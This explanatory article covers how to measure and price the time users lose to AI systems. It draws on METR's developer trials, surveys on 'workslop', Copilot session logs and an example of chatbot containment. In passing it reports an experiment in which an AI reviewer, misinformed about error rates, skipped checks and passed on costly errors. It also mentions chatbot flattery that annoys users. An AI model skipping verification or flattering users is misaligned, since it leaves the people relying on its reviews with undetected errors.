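# Valuing users' lost time as a harm in AI evaluation and objectives

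## What it means for an AI system to waste a user's time

People turn to AI systems largely to save time, but using one takes time too. A user writes a request, waits, reads what comes back, checks it, fixes it, and sometimes throws it away and starts again. Lost time is time that a person spends because of a system's fault or design and would rather have spent otherwise. Experimenters can count it with a clock. Economists have long put prices on hours of waiting and travelling, and courts have had to decide whether a wasted afternoon deserves compensation. Counting and pricing meet in one identity:

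harm = minutes lost × value of a minute

Minutes count as lost only relative to a baseline, the situation the person would otherwise have been in. The value of a minute is the money the person would pay to save it, which varies with the person and the circumstances.

### Where the minutes go

In the order in which a user meets them, the parts are:

1. writing the prompt, including finding the material the system needs;
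2. waiting for the output, which costs most when the user can do nothing else of value in the meantime (blocked waiting);
3. answering clarifying questions, which a system puts to the user to settle what is wanted;
4. reading the output;
5. checking it against sources, tests or the user's own knowledge;
6. correcting it, by hand or with another round of prompting;
7. redoing the work after a failure.

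Review time is the time spent reading and checking. People who work without AI also read, check and correct, so not every minute on the list is lost. The time lost is the total with the system minus the total under the baseline.

An AI system can also waste the time of someone who never used it. A post on hidde.blog calls this "second-hand burdening" and illustrates it with a composite story drawn from several real workplaces. Bob spends two minutes generating product descriptions for an air fryer page. Alice, his manager, needs almost a full day to document the errors, including a wrong voltage and two invented features. Although anecdotal, the story shows that counting only Bob's time would leave out Alice's. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes unintended harm to the user from unintended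 harm to outsiders. It also argues that most safety tests score single responses and so miss harms that build up over a conversation. The paper is concerned with dependence and manipulation, but the argument also applies to lost time, because a test that stops after the first answer cannot capture a user's third request to fix the same paragraph.

### The 20-minute task

A made-up example shows how the parts add up. A task takes 20 minutes unaided. With an AI system the user spends 2 minutes on the prompt, 1 waiting and 5 checking. In 70% of cases the output passes and the user is done after 8 minutes. In the other 30% it fails, and the user does the whole task by hand, for a total of 28. The expected time is

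8 + 0.3 × 20 = 14 minutes,

a mean saving of 6.

If the failure rate is *f*, the mean saving falls to zero when 8 + 20*f* = 20, which gives a break-even rate of 12/20, or 60%. In general, the break-even rate is one minus the overhead (prompting, waiting and checking) divided by the unaided time. A full redo is the harshest assumption, but if the user can repair a failed output in *r* minutes, the break-even rate becomes 12/*r*. When repairs take less than 12 minutes, the user saves time on average even if every output fails.

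*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, includes a calculation with the same structure. Its tasks took human experts 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109. GPT-5, a leading model of that year, was 90 times faster than the experts if only the model's working time is counted. The speedup falls to 1.12 times after including the review and a full redo by the expert whenever the model's version was not judged better than the expert's. By the break-even formula, a model in this workflow saves time only if it fails less than about 72% of the time. GPT-5 failed 61% of the time and the older GPT-4o failed 87.5%, so using GPT-4o was slower than working alone.

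This standard is strict, since graders most often described GPT-5's losing entries as acceptable but weaker than the human's. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) therefore varies the time lost to a failed draft from none to the time needed for a full redo, which gives a speedup of between 1.12 and 3.56 times. Neither figure includes the time to write the prompt, because the test supplied every prompt.

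### Net loss and gross loss

The saving of 6 minutes per task is a net figure. If 1,000 people each do the 20-minute task once, the 700 whose output passes save 12 minutes each, or 8,400 in total, and the 300 whose output fails lose 8 minutes each. The gross loss, which counts only the people who lost time, is 2,400 minutes, or 2.4 per task, and the net saving is 6,000 minutes. At the break-even failure rate of 60%, the net loss is zero, but 60% of users still lose 8 minutes each.

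*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) formalizes this split. It defines the harm of an action as the expected shortfall against a default action, counting only the cases that turn out worse, and proves that the change in expected utility equals expected benefit minus expected harm. In the example, that is 8.4 − 2.4 = 6. The paper illustrates harm with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but only the second kills people who would have lived without it. Like the first treatment, a tool that always finished the 20-minute task in exactly 14 minutes would do no harm, and it would save the same time on average as the tool in the example. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a second measure, the harm rate, which is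 the share of individuals who do worse under the option that is better on average. In the 20-minute example, it is 30%.

The gross time lost to failures matters more when the same people keep experiencing them. Someone who does the task every day will have both successes and failures and save time overall over a month, so for that person the failures are mostly irritating variance.

Gross loss is also much harder to measure. The example assumes that every user would have needed 20 minutes without AI, but in a real trial each task is done only once, with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo reanalysed one trial with software developers and could only narrow the share of tasks on which AI helped to between 3% and 82%.

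### Lost compared with what?

Every figure so far uses working without AI as the baseline, but two other baselines are also reasonable. One is a better AI system, such as one that has the same 8 minutes of overhead but fails 10% of the time, and succeeds wherever the original system does. The other is a human agent. To keep the numbers simple, we assume that the user spends 2 minutes explaining the task and 3 minutes checking the result, and that the agent gets it right.

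| Baseline | User's expected minutes under it | Average effect of the original AI | When its output passes (70%) | When its output fails (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | saves 6 | saves 12 | loses 8 |
| Better AI | 10 | loses 4 | no difference | loses 20 in two cases out of three, otherwise no difference |
| Human agent | 5 | loses 9 | loses 3 | loses 23 |

So the same system saves 6 minutes or wastes 9. The last row leaves out the agent's working time, which costs money.

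Richens and colleagues vary the default with the question. They use a placebo when asking whether a drug does harm and standard clinical practice when asking about negligence. The same approach suits lost time. The first baseline fits the question of whether a person should have used AI at all, the second whether a developer's design wasted time, and the third whether a company made its customers lose time by replacing staff with a chatbot. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) uses two of these baselines together, counting a person as harmed if they end up worse off than they would be without the AI companion or with a more responsibly designed one.

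One objection to the better-AI baseline is that a smaller benefit is not obviously a harm. A system that saves everybody 6 minutes still helps them, even if a better one would have saved them 10, and Knox and colleagues do not count a mere failure to benefit as harm. Without some limit, every system wastes time compared with next year's model. A sensible limit is to compare a system only with designs that its developer could have shipped at the time and at similar cost.

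Using several baselines can also make comparisons circular. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show this in *Counterfactual Harm* with three tuberculosis treatments, and their example can be restated in minutes. Tool A takes 15 minutes five times out of six and 30 otherwise. Tool B takes 10 or 25 minutes with equal chance. Tool C takes 20 minutes five times out of six and 5 otherwise. If the times are independent, then more often than not B is faster than A, C is faster than B, and A is faster than C, so counting winners and losers pair by pair can't identify a best tool. All three average 17.5 minutes, and Sawant and Stensrud conclude that expected utility is the safer guide. The circle is a good reason not to rank systems by the number of users who lose time, but a weaker reason to ignore those users, because measuring every option against one fixed baseline also removes it.

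### From minutes to harm

If, for illustration, every user's hour were worth $30, the 20-minute task would bring a net gain of $3 and a gross loss of $1.20 per use. But a minute lost to a failure just before a deadline may be worth far more than a minute saved on a quiet morning. The gains in the example outweigh the losses only if a lost minute is worth less than 3.5 times a saved one (8.4 divided by 2.4). When the value of a minute varies, an evaluator has to apply the identity separately to each kind of minute before adding up the products.

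Effort and annoyance should affect the value placed on each lost minute, not the number of minutes counted. Waiting ten minutes while blocked takes no effort, proofreading a contract for two minutes may take a great deal, and a chatbot's flattery can annoy a user without taking more than a second. People would pay more to avoid unpleasant or tiring minutes, so those minutes have a higher price. Adding extra minutes for effort or annoyance would count the same harm twice.

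Time spent checking needs separate treatment because some of it is well spent. Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a brief that takes ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks it against company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in 6. Judged on time alone, the second analyst does better, but she has passed two errors on to whoever finds them. In the 20-minute task, skipping the check cuts the user's time to 3 minutes but lets through the 30% of outputs that are bad. If the check catches every failure, skipping it saves time overall only when a bad output takes less than about 37 minutes to deal with later.

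Lijo's model gives a more general threshold. Checking is worthwhile when the system's error rate exceeds the average time needed to find an error divided by the extra time lost if it is missed. If an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to clean up after a miss, the threshold is about 0.85%. Lijo also ran an experiment with an AI model as the reviewer. When it was told that 3% of drafts were wrong but the true rate was 30%, it saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of downstream losses, based on the time values assigned in the experiment. People may behave differently, but if they skipped the same checks, they would lose time in the same way.

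Time that users spend checking an AI system's output should count as lost only if better design would have spared it. If linked sources would have cut a 5-minute check to 2 minutes with the same errors caught, 3 minutes are lost. A measure that treated all checking time as waste would favour systems that lull users into checking too little.

### Lost time in published lists of AI harms

Lists of AI harms mostly mention time in passing. The clearest early entry is in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), a review of computing research that sorts harms into five types. One type, quality-of-service harms, arises when a system works worse for some social groups. It includes "increased labor", the extra burden ("e.g., time spent") on members of those groups to make a product work as well for them as for others. The paper's example is speech recognition.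 One study it cites found word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and people whom the software misheard had to change how they talked. Because such failures repeatedly affect the same people, a good average hides them and they don't even out over time. However, the category covers only unequal burdens, so it excludes a system that wastes everyone's time equally.

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) defines nine types of harm and dozens of specific ones, from defamation to electronic waste, but does not include lost time. The nearest entries are loss of earnings, loss of opportunity and disruption of business operations. Abercrombie and colleagues refined the list using incidents from a public repository built largely on media reports, which may explain the gap, since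 the media rarely report the loss of a few minutes. Knox and colleagues, however, name time, along with money, attention and effort, as a resource whose loss is an instrumental harm, meaning it is bad because it leaves people less able to get the things that matter in themselves.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to build a list of harms from 575,000 Reddit posts. One of its 47 subcategories, "Workflow Friction and Operational Disruption", covers wasted time and effort and excludes expressions of annoyance, which have a separate entry. It holds 77,377 posts, about 13% of the total and more than any other subcategory except minor annoyances. Other entries also involve lost time, because users must repeat ignored instructions, explain forgotten context again or debug faulty code. The posts come from a young, largely American and self-selected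 group, and the model that sorted them makes some mistakes. The counts therefore show that people complain about lost time, but they don't measure how much time people lose.

Rowe and colleagues suggest that routine usability complaints of this kind are a lower priority for policymakers because ordinary product improvement can deal with them. Most are probably minor individually, but a gross loss of 2.4 minutes per task adds up to 40,000 hours over a million tasks.

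## Controlled experiments that time people with and without AI

Experimenters can time each task only once, with AI or without it, so they randomly choose who uses AI, or which tasks it is used for, and compare average times. With enough people or tasks, AI is the only systematic difference between the two groups, so the gap between their averages is the net time lost or saved by using AI.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

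*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, using AI tools from the first half of 2025. METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they knew well, after five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Defining the tasks in advance matters because AI can make people write longer code for the same task, so counting lines of code would overstate their speed.

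The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed than when it wasn't, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. For a job that took 119 minutes with AI, a 20% saving implies that it would have taken 149 minutes without AI (119 divided by 0.8), but the real figure is about 100. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

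The developers misjudged the effect of AI, but they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated reasonably well with the actual times (0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it).

To measure how developers spent their time, Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings at intervals of about ten seconds, keeping 84 hours of usable video from 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing AI output and sitting idle. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of the time and waiting took 4%, which would be about 11 minutes and 5 minutes of the 119-minute job. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code.

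The 19% figure adjusts for task difficulty. The raw gap was 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts. The times are self-reported, although other ways of measuring the outcome gave similar results. The bottom of the interval is only 2%, so the data are also consistent with a loss too small to matter.

The result may not hold in other settings. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the developers knew a lot that wasn't written down and that the AI lacked. They lost more time on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues say that the same tools might well save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The models are also old by now, so the 19% slowdown shouldn't be used as an estimate for the coding agents of late 2026.

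It is unclear whether the extra 19 minutes were lost time. Some of the developers said working with AI took less effort, and a person who would knowingly choose 119 easy minutes over 100 hard ones has lost nothing by the definition used here. But these developers didn't know they were making that trade, so their willingness to keep using the tool doesn't show whether they would have accepted it.

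### Trials that found savings

Other experiments, mostly on tasks that start from scratch, found instead that AI saved time. Becker and colleagues cite earlier experiments with savings of 21% and 56%. The 56% saving was on writing a very basic web server, a program that probably appeared many times in the AI models' training data.

*Design-System-Aware Development with AI* (2026) timed developers building two detailed app interfaces and found that AI saved up to 69% of their time. The average fell from 536 to 164 minutes for those using Angular, a web framework, and from 388 to 163 for those building for Android phones. On the platform with the smallest gain, it fell from 593 to 316, or 47%. The interfaces built with AI were also more complete, so the savings didn't come from leaving work unfinished. Times also varied much less between developers who used AI, which is encouraging for gross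 loss because it makes it less likely that some people lose hours.

*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller savings in a trial with 50 professional designers and 50 product managers. Everyone was assigned three standard design tasks, and some had access to Figma Make, a tool that turns written requests into working prototypes. Among people who completed the tasks, those with the tool took about 20% less time, and product managers gained more than designers. All the authors work for Figma, which sells the tool.

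Comparing only finishers can understate lost time, because a person who struggles with a tool for an hour and gives up has lost the whole hour but isn't counted. It can also overstate lost time, because a tool that helps slow workers finish tasks they would otherwise abandon raises the average time of its own group.

These results are compatible with METR's. It is easier to save time for a product manager who can't draw an interface, and so is slow without AI, than for a programmer who has worked on the same code for five years and is already fast.

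### Why the follow-up gave no clear answer

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why its results were largely inconclusive. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code projects. The design was nearly the same as the first trial's, but METR paid developers $50 an hour.

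| Experiment | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. METR (2026) nevertheless believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and considers the estimates an unreliable measure of how much.

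The main problem is that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join the study because they would have had to do half their tasks, chosen by coin flip, without it. The lower pay probably made refusing easier. Others took part but held back certain tasks, and 30% to 50% of the developers said they did this when asked. One described holding back tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand, because having to do them by hand would be so painful. Some were also less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

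Leaving a single task out of an experiment can greatly change the measured time saving. In a made-up case, a developer has ten tasks. Nine take 2 hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the experiment, the measured saving is zero.

METR therefore considers its estimates a probable lower bound on the real saving, though it notes that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority. But developers chose which tasks to hold back using their own sense of where AI helps, which was wrong by about 40 percentage points in the first trial. AI may have helped less with some of the missing tasks than they expected. Still, it would be hard to imagine a difference as large as 20 hours against 2 if there were none.

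The gaps matter less for gross loss. If the held-back tasks are mostly ones that AI does well, the data still include the tasks on which it wastes time, so the estimate of total minutes lost is roughly right even though the estimate of net saving is too low.

The developers who refused turned down $50 an hour, which shows that they value having AI but not that it saves them time. One developer compared working "the old fashioned way" to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber, which is a complaint about effort as much as about time.

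### Timing people who run several agents at once

Another difficulty was that some developers in the second experiment no longer knew how long a task took. An agent, an AI system that carries out a job in many steps by itself, can run for half an hour while its user does something else.

Suppose a developer spends 5 minutes setting an agent to work on task A, works on task B for the 30 minutes the agent runs, and then spends 10 minutes checking A. Task A took 45 minutes from start to finish but only 15 minutes of the developer's time. Reporting 45 minutes for A and 30 for B would count 75 minutes of work in a 45-minute period. The correct figure for A is 15 minutes, but it would be 45 if the developer had had nothing useful to do during the run, because the 30 minutes of waiting would then count. Switching between tasks may also slow the developer's progress on B, where the effect could be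 easy to miss. If B was one of the no-AI tasks in the same experiment, this would make working without AI look slower than it is.

METR (2026) measured time differently, using 5,305 records of sessions with the coding agent Claude Code from seven of its own technical staff in January 2026. It divided the day into 10-minute windows and counted a window as working time if the person had typed at least one message in it. A window counted only once, even if three sessions were running. An AI judge then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful results by hand. The judge credited failed work with zero minutes, but the person's time on it still counted, so failures lowered the score.

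By this measure, the seven people did their AI-assisted work between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as by hand. The person with the largest speedup ran more than two main agents at once on average, and the others ran between 1.05 and 1.52. This fits the idea that much of the time saved comes from parallel work, and METR concludes that trials which time one task after another may understate what AI can do. But seven people are too few to prove it, and METR treats the ratios as a soft upper limit. The judge usually estimated longer times than humans did, and people give agents the tasks they expect them to handle. Several staff members estimated a smaller speedup for themselves than the judge did, which is unusual for users. The windows can also miss review time, because half an hour spent reading code without typing a message isn't counted.

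METR's newest design avoids several of these problems. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published at the end of November, gave every participant the same task of speeding up a script that trains an AI model. Participants were randomly assigned to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both from Anthropic, and each had eight hours of active human time. The Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 users got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Participants can't hold back tasks, and nobody has to work without AI.

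The pilot has no unaided group, so it can't show whether either model beats working alone. It uses the better-AI baseline, by which an Opus 4.6 user loses 3.6 hours out of eight, provided that Anthropic could have shipped something as good as Fable 5 at the time. The pilot also counts only active time, which leaves out time spent blocked and waiting. That is fine for a researcher with other work to do, but less so for a customer who can only wait.

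### The speedup illusion

People other than programmers also misjudge how AI affects their time. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,237 American adults and 24 short tasks, such as summarizing an article or explaining how to boil an egg. Half the tasks were easy, such as naming one Olympic medallist, and half were harder, such as naming ten. Of the participants, 401 only predicted how long the tasks would take. The other 836 did the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o in a chat window, while a hidden timer ran. Yu and colleagues excluded wrong and careless answers, so they compared only people who did the tasks properly.

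People expected AI to save them 68.5 seconds per task, but expected only 17 seconds from the help of a person described as highly intelligent. Tasks with AI took 57.8 seconds longer than people had predicted, so nearly all of the expected saving failed to occur. People predicted their time working alone much more accurately, to within about 3 seconds on average.

AI saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks but made no detectable difference on the easy ones. Only three of the 24 individual tasks were clearly faster with AI: finding ten other words for "enjoy", summarizing a long article and editing a long text.

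Yu and colleagues also split the time with AI into writing the prompt, waiting for the model, and dealing with the response. Waiting took just 2.89 seconds. Overall, people divided the rest about evenly between the prompt and the response, but the balance varied by task. When they had to process or summarize information, they spent 33 seconds longer on the prompt than on the response. On a logic puzzle, GPT-4o gave long responses full of symbols, and people spent 114 seconds longer on the response than on the prompt. AI added almost two minutes to the time this puzzle took, although people had predicted it would save more than two minutes.

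GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably explain the puzzle better. But a faster model could remove at most 3 seconds of waiting from the average task. Any larger saving would have to come from prompts that are quicker to write or answers that are quicker to use. Every task also took less than five minutes, where the overhead of asking matters most, so the result can't be extended to a job that takes a day.

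People most likely overestimate how much time AI will save because it makes work easier, and easy work feels quick. Participants rated their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale when they had AI, including on tasks where it saved no time. Those who copied the instructions straight into the chat window felt even less effort but finished no sooner. People who said they disliked thinking predicted larger time savings. People who used AI more often were no more accurate in their predictions, so ordinary experience doesn't seem to correct the error.

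Yu and colleagues compared predictions with the times of other people, most of whom had made no prediction, so their study can't show whether doing a task corrects the belief. METR's developers had done the tasks, and their estimate of the time AI saved them fell only from 24% beforehand to 20% afterward. Both findings cast doubt on any method that asks users how much time they lost, as most surveys of time lost at work do. They also mean that a user's decision to keep using a system is weak evidence that it saves time. The drop in effort is still a benefit, but it should be reflected in the value assigned to each minute rather than in the number of minutes lost.

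### Did clarifying questions save time or cut checking?

Finishing faster saves time only if the work is as good. The developers in METR's study had to get their code through each project's normal review, and Yu and colleagues excluded wrong answers. An experiment from November 2026 shows how working faster can affect quality.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. Everyone then got a recommendation of about 200 words. Each person saw three of these, one correct and two with a planted mistake that broke a stated requirement. For example, the smart lock had to be working within a week, but the faulty recommendation was for one that would take two weeks to arrive.

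People who had answered the questions spent 55.0 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 80.7 seconds for the others. They also spent less time on correct recommendations (53.3 versus 75.5 seconds), and no longer on faulty ones than on correct ones. They felt better understood and more satisfied.

Some of this is probably time well saved. The recommendations fitted people's wishes better, and people asked for changes on grounds of taste in 11% of cases, down from 19%. They had also just thought about two of the three choices in each scenario, which may have made the text quicker to read.

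But they also let more mistakes through, accepting 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the group without questions. Among those who were asked questions, people accepted 60% of the recommendations whose mistake lay in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it lay elsewhere. Someone who has said that they want to install the lock themselves, and reads that they will, may consider installation settled and not notice the delivery date. The questioned group also reported less need to double-check. I think part of the 26 seconds was skipped checking, though we can't tell from the experiment how much. The share of people who explicitly pointed out the mistake fell only from 38% to 30%, which could be chance.

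Whether the faster review saves time overall depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Two thirds of the recommendations in the experiment were faulty, so the 13 percentage point rise in accepted mistakes adds about 0.087 mistakes per recommendation. Saving 26 seconds on each review is then worthwhile only if a missed mistake takes less than about 5 minutes to put right, and a lock that arrives a week late will surely take longer. If just one recommendation in twenty were faulty, the limit would rise to a little over an hour. Both limits are generous because the review times leave out the time people spent answering the questions, which would cancel the saving if it took 26 seconds.

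### Minutes the clock leaves out

Even an accurate count of minutes saved can overstate what people gain, because they do more of whatever has become quick. METR separates two ratios, written here with *t* for the time one task takes, *x* for the number of such tasks, and 0 and 1 for before and after AI:

uplift on old tasks = Σ *t*₀*x*₀ / Σ *t*₁*x*₀

uplift on new tasks = Σ *t*₀*x*₁ / Σ *t*₁*x*₁

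AI's speedup can mean either how many times faster AI makes the work people did before they had it, or how many times longer their current work would take without it.

An analyst with a 40-hour week might write seven reports at 4 hours each and build one data dashboard in 12 hours. AI doesn't speed up the reports but cuts the time for a dashboard to 1 hour, so the analyst now writes the same seven reports and builds twelve dashboards. The old week's tasks would take 29 hours with AI, so uplift on old tasks is 40/29, or about 1.4. The new week's tasks would take 172 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 172/40, or 4.3. If asked how much faster the work goes now, the analyst may well say "four times". But if the company needed only one dashboard, the analyst spent the 11 hours AI freed on eleven dashboards it didn't need.

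METR (2026) expects the old-task ratio to be a lower bound on the true gain, at least when the time savings behind it are representative. The new-task ratio tends to overstate the gain. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median reported speedup was 3 times, while the same people put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Both figures are respondents' estimates, not measurements. METR's employees, who know about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group.

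Timing only the person who does a task can also miss the time it takes from other people. METR's trials counted the time developers spent on their code, including fixes after review, but not the time their colleagues spent reviewing it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. The firms chose when to adopt, so this is weaker evidence about cause than random assignment would give. After firms brought in agents, developers produced more code, but reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

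## Surveys and usage records of time lost to AI

Chen and Stratton found longer code reviews, which suggests that AI can move work from its user to a colleague. This is hard to time in an experiment because the colleague may work in another department and not open the file until the following week, so it is much easier to ask people about it.

### The workslop survey

BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025. They asked about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% had received some in the past month, and each instance took an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes to deal with. Respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop. BetterUp's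 *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* instead gives a sample of 1,004 and an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes. It also reports that 54% of managers had received workslop, compared with 38.5% of other staff.

Respondents had to judge whether AI had produced a document and whether the document was bad. People sent each other vague slides long before AI, so the 40% probably includes some bad work made without it. The answers about sending workslop are even less reliable. BetterUp reports that 53% admitted at least some of their own work might qualify, while Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports that 18% of AI users admitted sending it. Presumably the questions were worded differently.

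The survey measures gross loss. It covered only AI-made work that failed, so it doesn't subtract time saved by good work, such as a colleague's AI-drafted report that saves its readers an hour.

### How two hours became $9 million

BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, a figure that Axios traces to the respondents' average salary. For an organisation of 10,000 people, the calculation is

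10,000 × 0.40 × $186 × 12 months ≈ $8.9 million a year,

which BetterUp gives as $9 million. Some accounts, including one of BetterUp's own, call the $186 a cost "per employee", but then the total would be $22 million. Spread over the whole staff, the cost is about $74 a month each.

The monthly $186 must cover more than one incident, because otherwise an hour would be worth $96, the pay of someone earning about $200,000 a year. At a more ordinary $48 an hour, $186 pays for 3.9 hours, or two incidents a month. If those two incidents were 15.4% of the work a person received, that person would receive only 13 pieces of work a month, which seems low unless respondents were thinking only of substantial documents.

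The calculation assumes that people remember the past month accurately, that the month was typical and that an hour is worth what the employer pays for it. It also counts every minute spent on workslop as lost, which assumes the recipient would otherwise have spent no time on the work. But in BetterUp's survey, the 1 hour and 51 minutes was only about 20 minutes longer than recipients would have spent if the sender had done the work without AI. BetterUp researcher Alex Liebscher repeated this comparison to the journalist Katie Jacobs.

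If the baseline is working without AI, about 20 of the 111 minutes are lost, and the $9 million falls to about $1.6 million. The $9 million figure would be right only if the alternative were work that needed no attention from the recipient.

Neither figure is net of the time the sender saved. If using AI saved the sender 30 minutes and took 20 minutes of the recipient's time, the organisation gained 10 minutes, though the recipient did not. BetterUp calls the $9 million a minimum because it leaves out damaged relationships and staff turnover. Those costs may well be real, but the figure looks more like a maximum for the value of the time lost.

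BetterUp's 2026 follow-up, *Workslop*, reports similar results from nearly 2,300 workers in the US, Canada and the UK, surveyed between September 2025 and March 2026. Among Canadian desk workers, 44% had received workslop in the past month. Each instance still took about two hours to fix, and the estimated cost for 10,000 employees was over 12 million Canadian dollars a year. In a separate BetterUp survey of leaders, 84% said that AI saved them time, 6.5 hours a week on average. That is about 28 hours a month, far more than the 4 hours or so behind the $186. Subtracting one from the other would mean little, because the groups differ and both numbers rely on recollection.

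### Programmers who labelled their own sessions

Researchers can record people at work instead of relying on their memories of a whole month. For *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues recorded 21 programmers using GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next few lines of code as they typed.

Each programmer worked on an assigned task for up to about 20 minutes. Software logged when a suggestion appeared and when the programmer accepted or rejected it. Between those events a programmer might have been reading, thinking or typing, and the log didn't record which. So as soon as they finished, participants watched a recording of their screen and gave each interval one of 12 labels, such as "waiting for suggestion" or "prompt crafting". They assigned 3,137 labels in all. Mozannar and colleagues dropped the intervals that participants couldn't identify, which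 made up 6.5% of the time.

Programmers using Copilot spent 22.4% of the average session checking its suggestions, more than on any other activity. They spent 14% writing new code and 4.2% waiting. Activities that exist only because of Copilot, including prompting it and editing its suggestions, took up 51.5% in total. In a typical 12-minute session, that would be a little under 3 minutes of checking, half a minute of waiting and about 6 minutes on all Copilot-related activities.

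Nobody did the tasks without Copilot, so these shares don't show how much time Copilot wasted. Of the 21 participants, 17 agreed that Copilot had made them faster, but the developers in METR's study believed the same about the AI tools they used and were wrong.

The study's more lasting result is that ordinary logs miss some of the time programmers spend checking suggestions. Programmers often accepted a suggestion before reading it, for instance because the editor displays accepted code in colour. For these suggestions, the log showed an average of 3.25 seconds of checking before acceptance, but the average rose to 15.21 seconds when later checking was included. Programmers later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of the ones they had checked first.

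The acceptance rate, a common measure of a coding assistant's quality, therefore rises when people put off checking its suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues recommend counting the suggestions still in the code after a period such as ten minutes.

The percentages are out of date, since they describe Copilot as it was in August 2022, and 11 of the 21 participants had never used it before. In METR's screen recordings from 2025, participants spent only 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, but the tools, tasks and labels were all different, so the lower figure doesn't show that checking got quicker. METR's records of Claude Code sessions from January 2026 are newer, but they too can miss time spent reading code. Missing that time probably matters more now than it did with Copilot, because an agent can deliver hundreds of lines at once and its user can read them at any time, in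 any program.

### How containment can rise while customers lose time

Containment, a customer service measure, has the same weakness. It is the share of contacts that end without a human agent, so it includes contacts where the customer gave up. A company that pays for human agents has good reason to track it, and the customer also benefits if the chatbot solves the problem.

Suppose 1,000 customers have a billing problem. The chatbot can solve it for 400 of them, in 5 minutes each. The other 600 need a person, and each spends 3 minutes with the chatbot and then 12 minutes with the person. The company then hides the option to speak to a person, so these 600 spend 10 minutes with the chatbot instead of 3. Half of them find the option and get through. The other half give up, try again the next day, and reach a person after another 10 minutes with the chatbot. In the last column of the table,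 half of those who give up never come back.

| | Option visible | Option hidden, everyone returns | Option hidden, half of those who gave up never return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,150 |
| Containment | 40% | 54% | 61% |
| Average minutes per customer | 11 | 18.2 | 14.9 |
| Customers with the problem unsolved | 0 | 0 | 150 |

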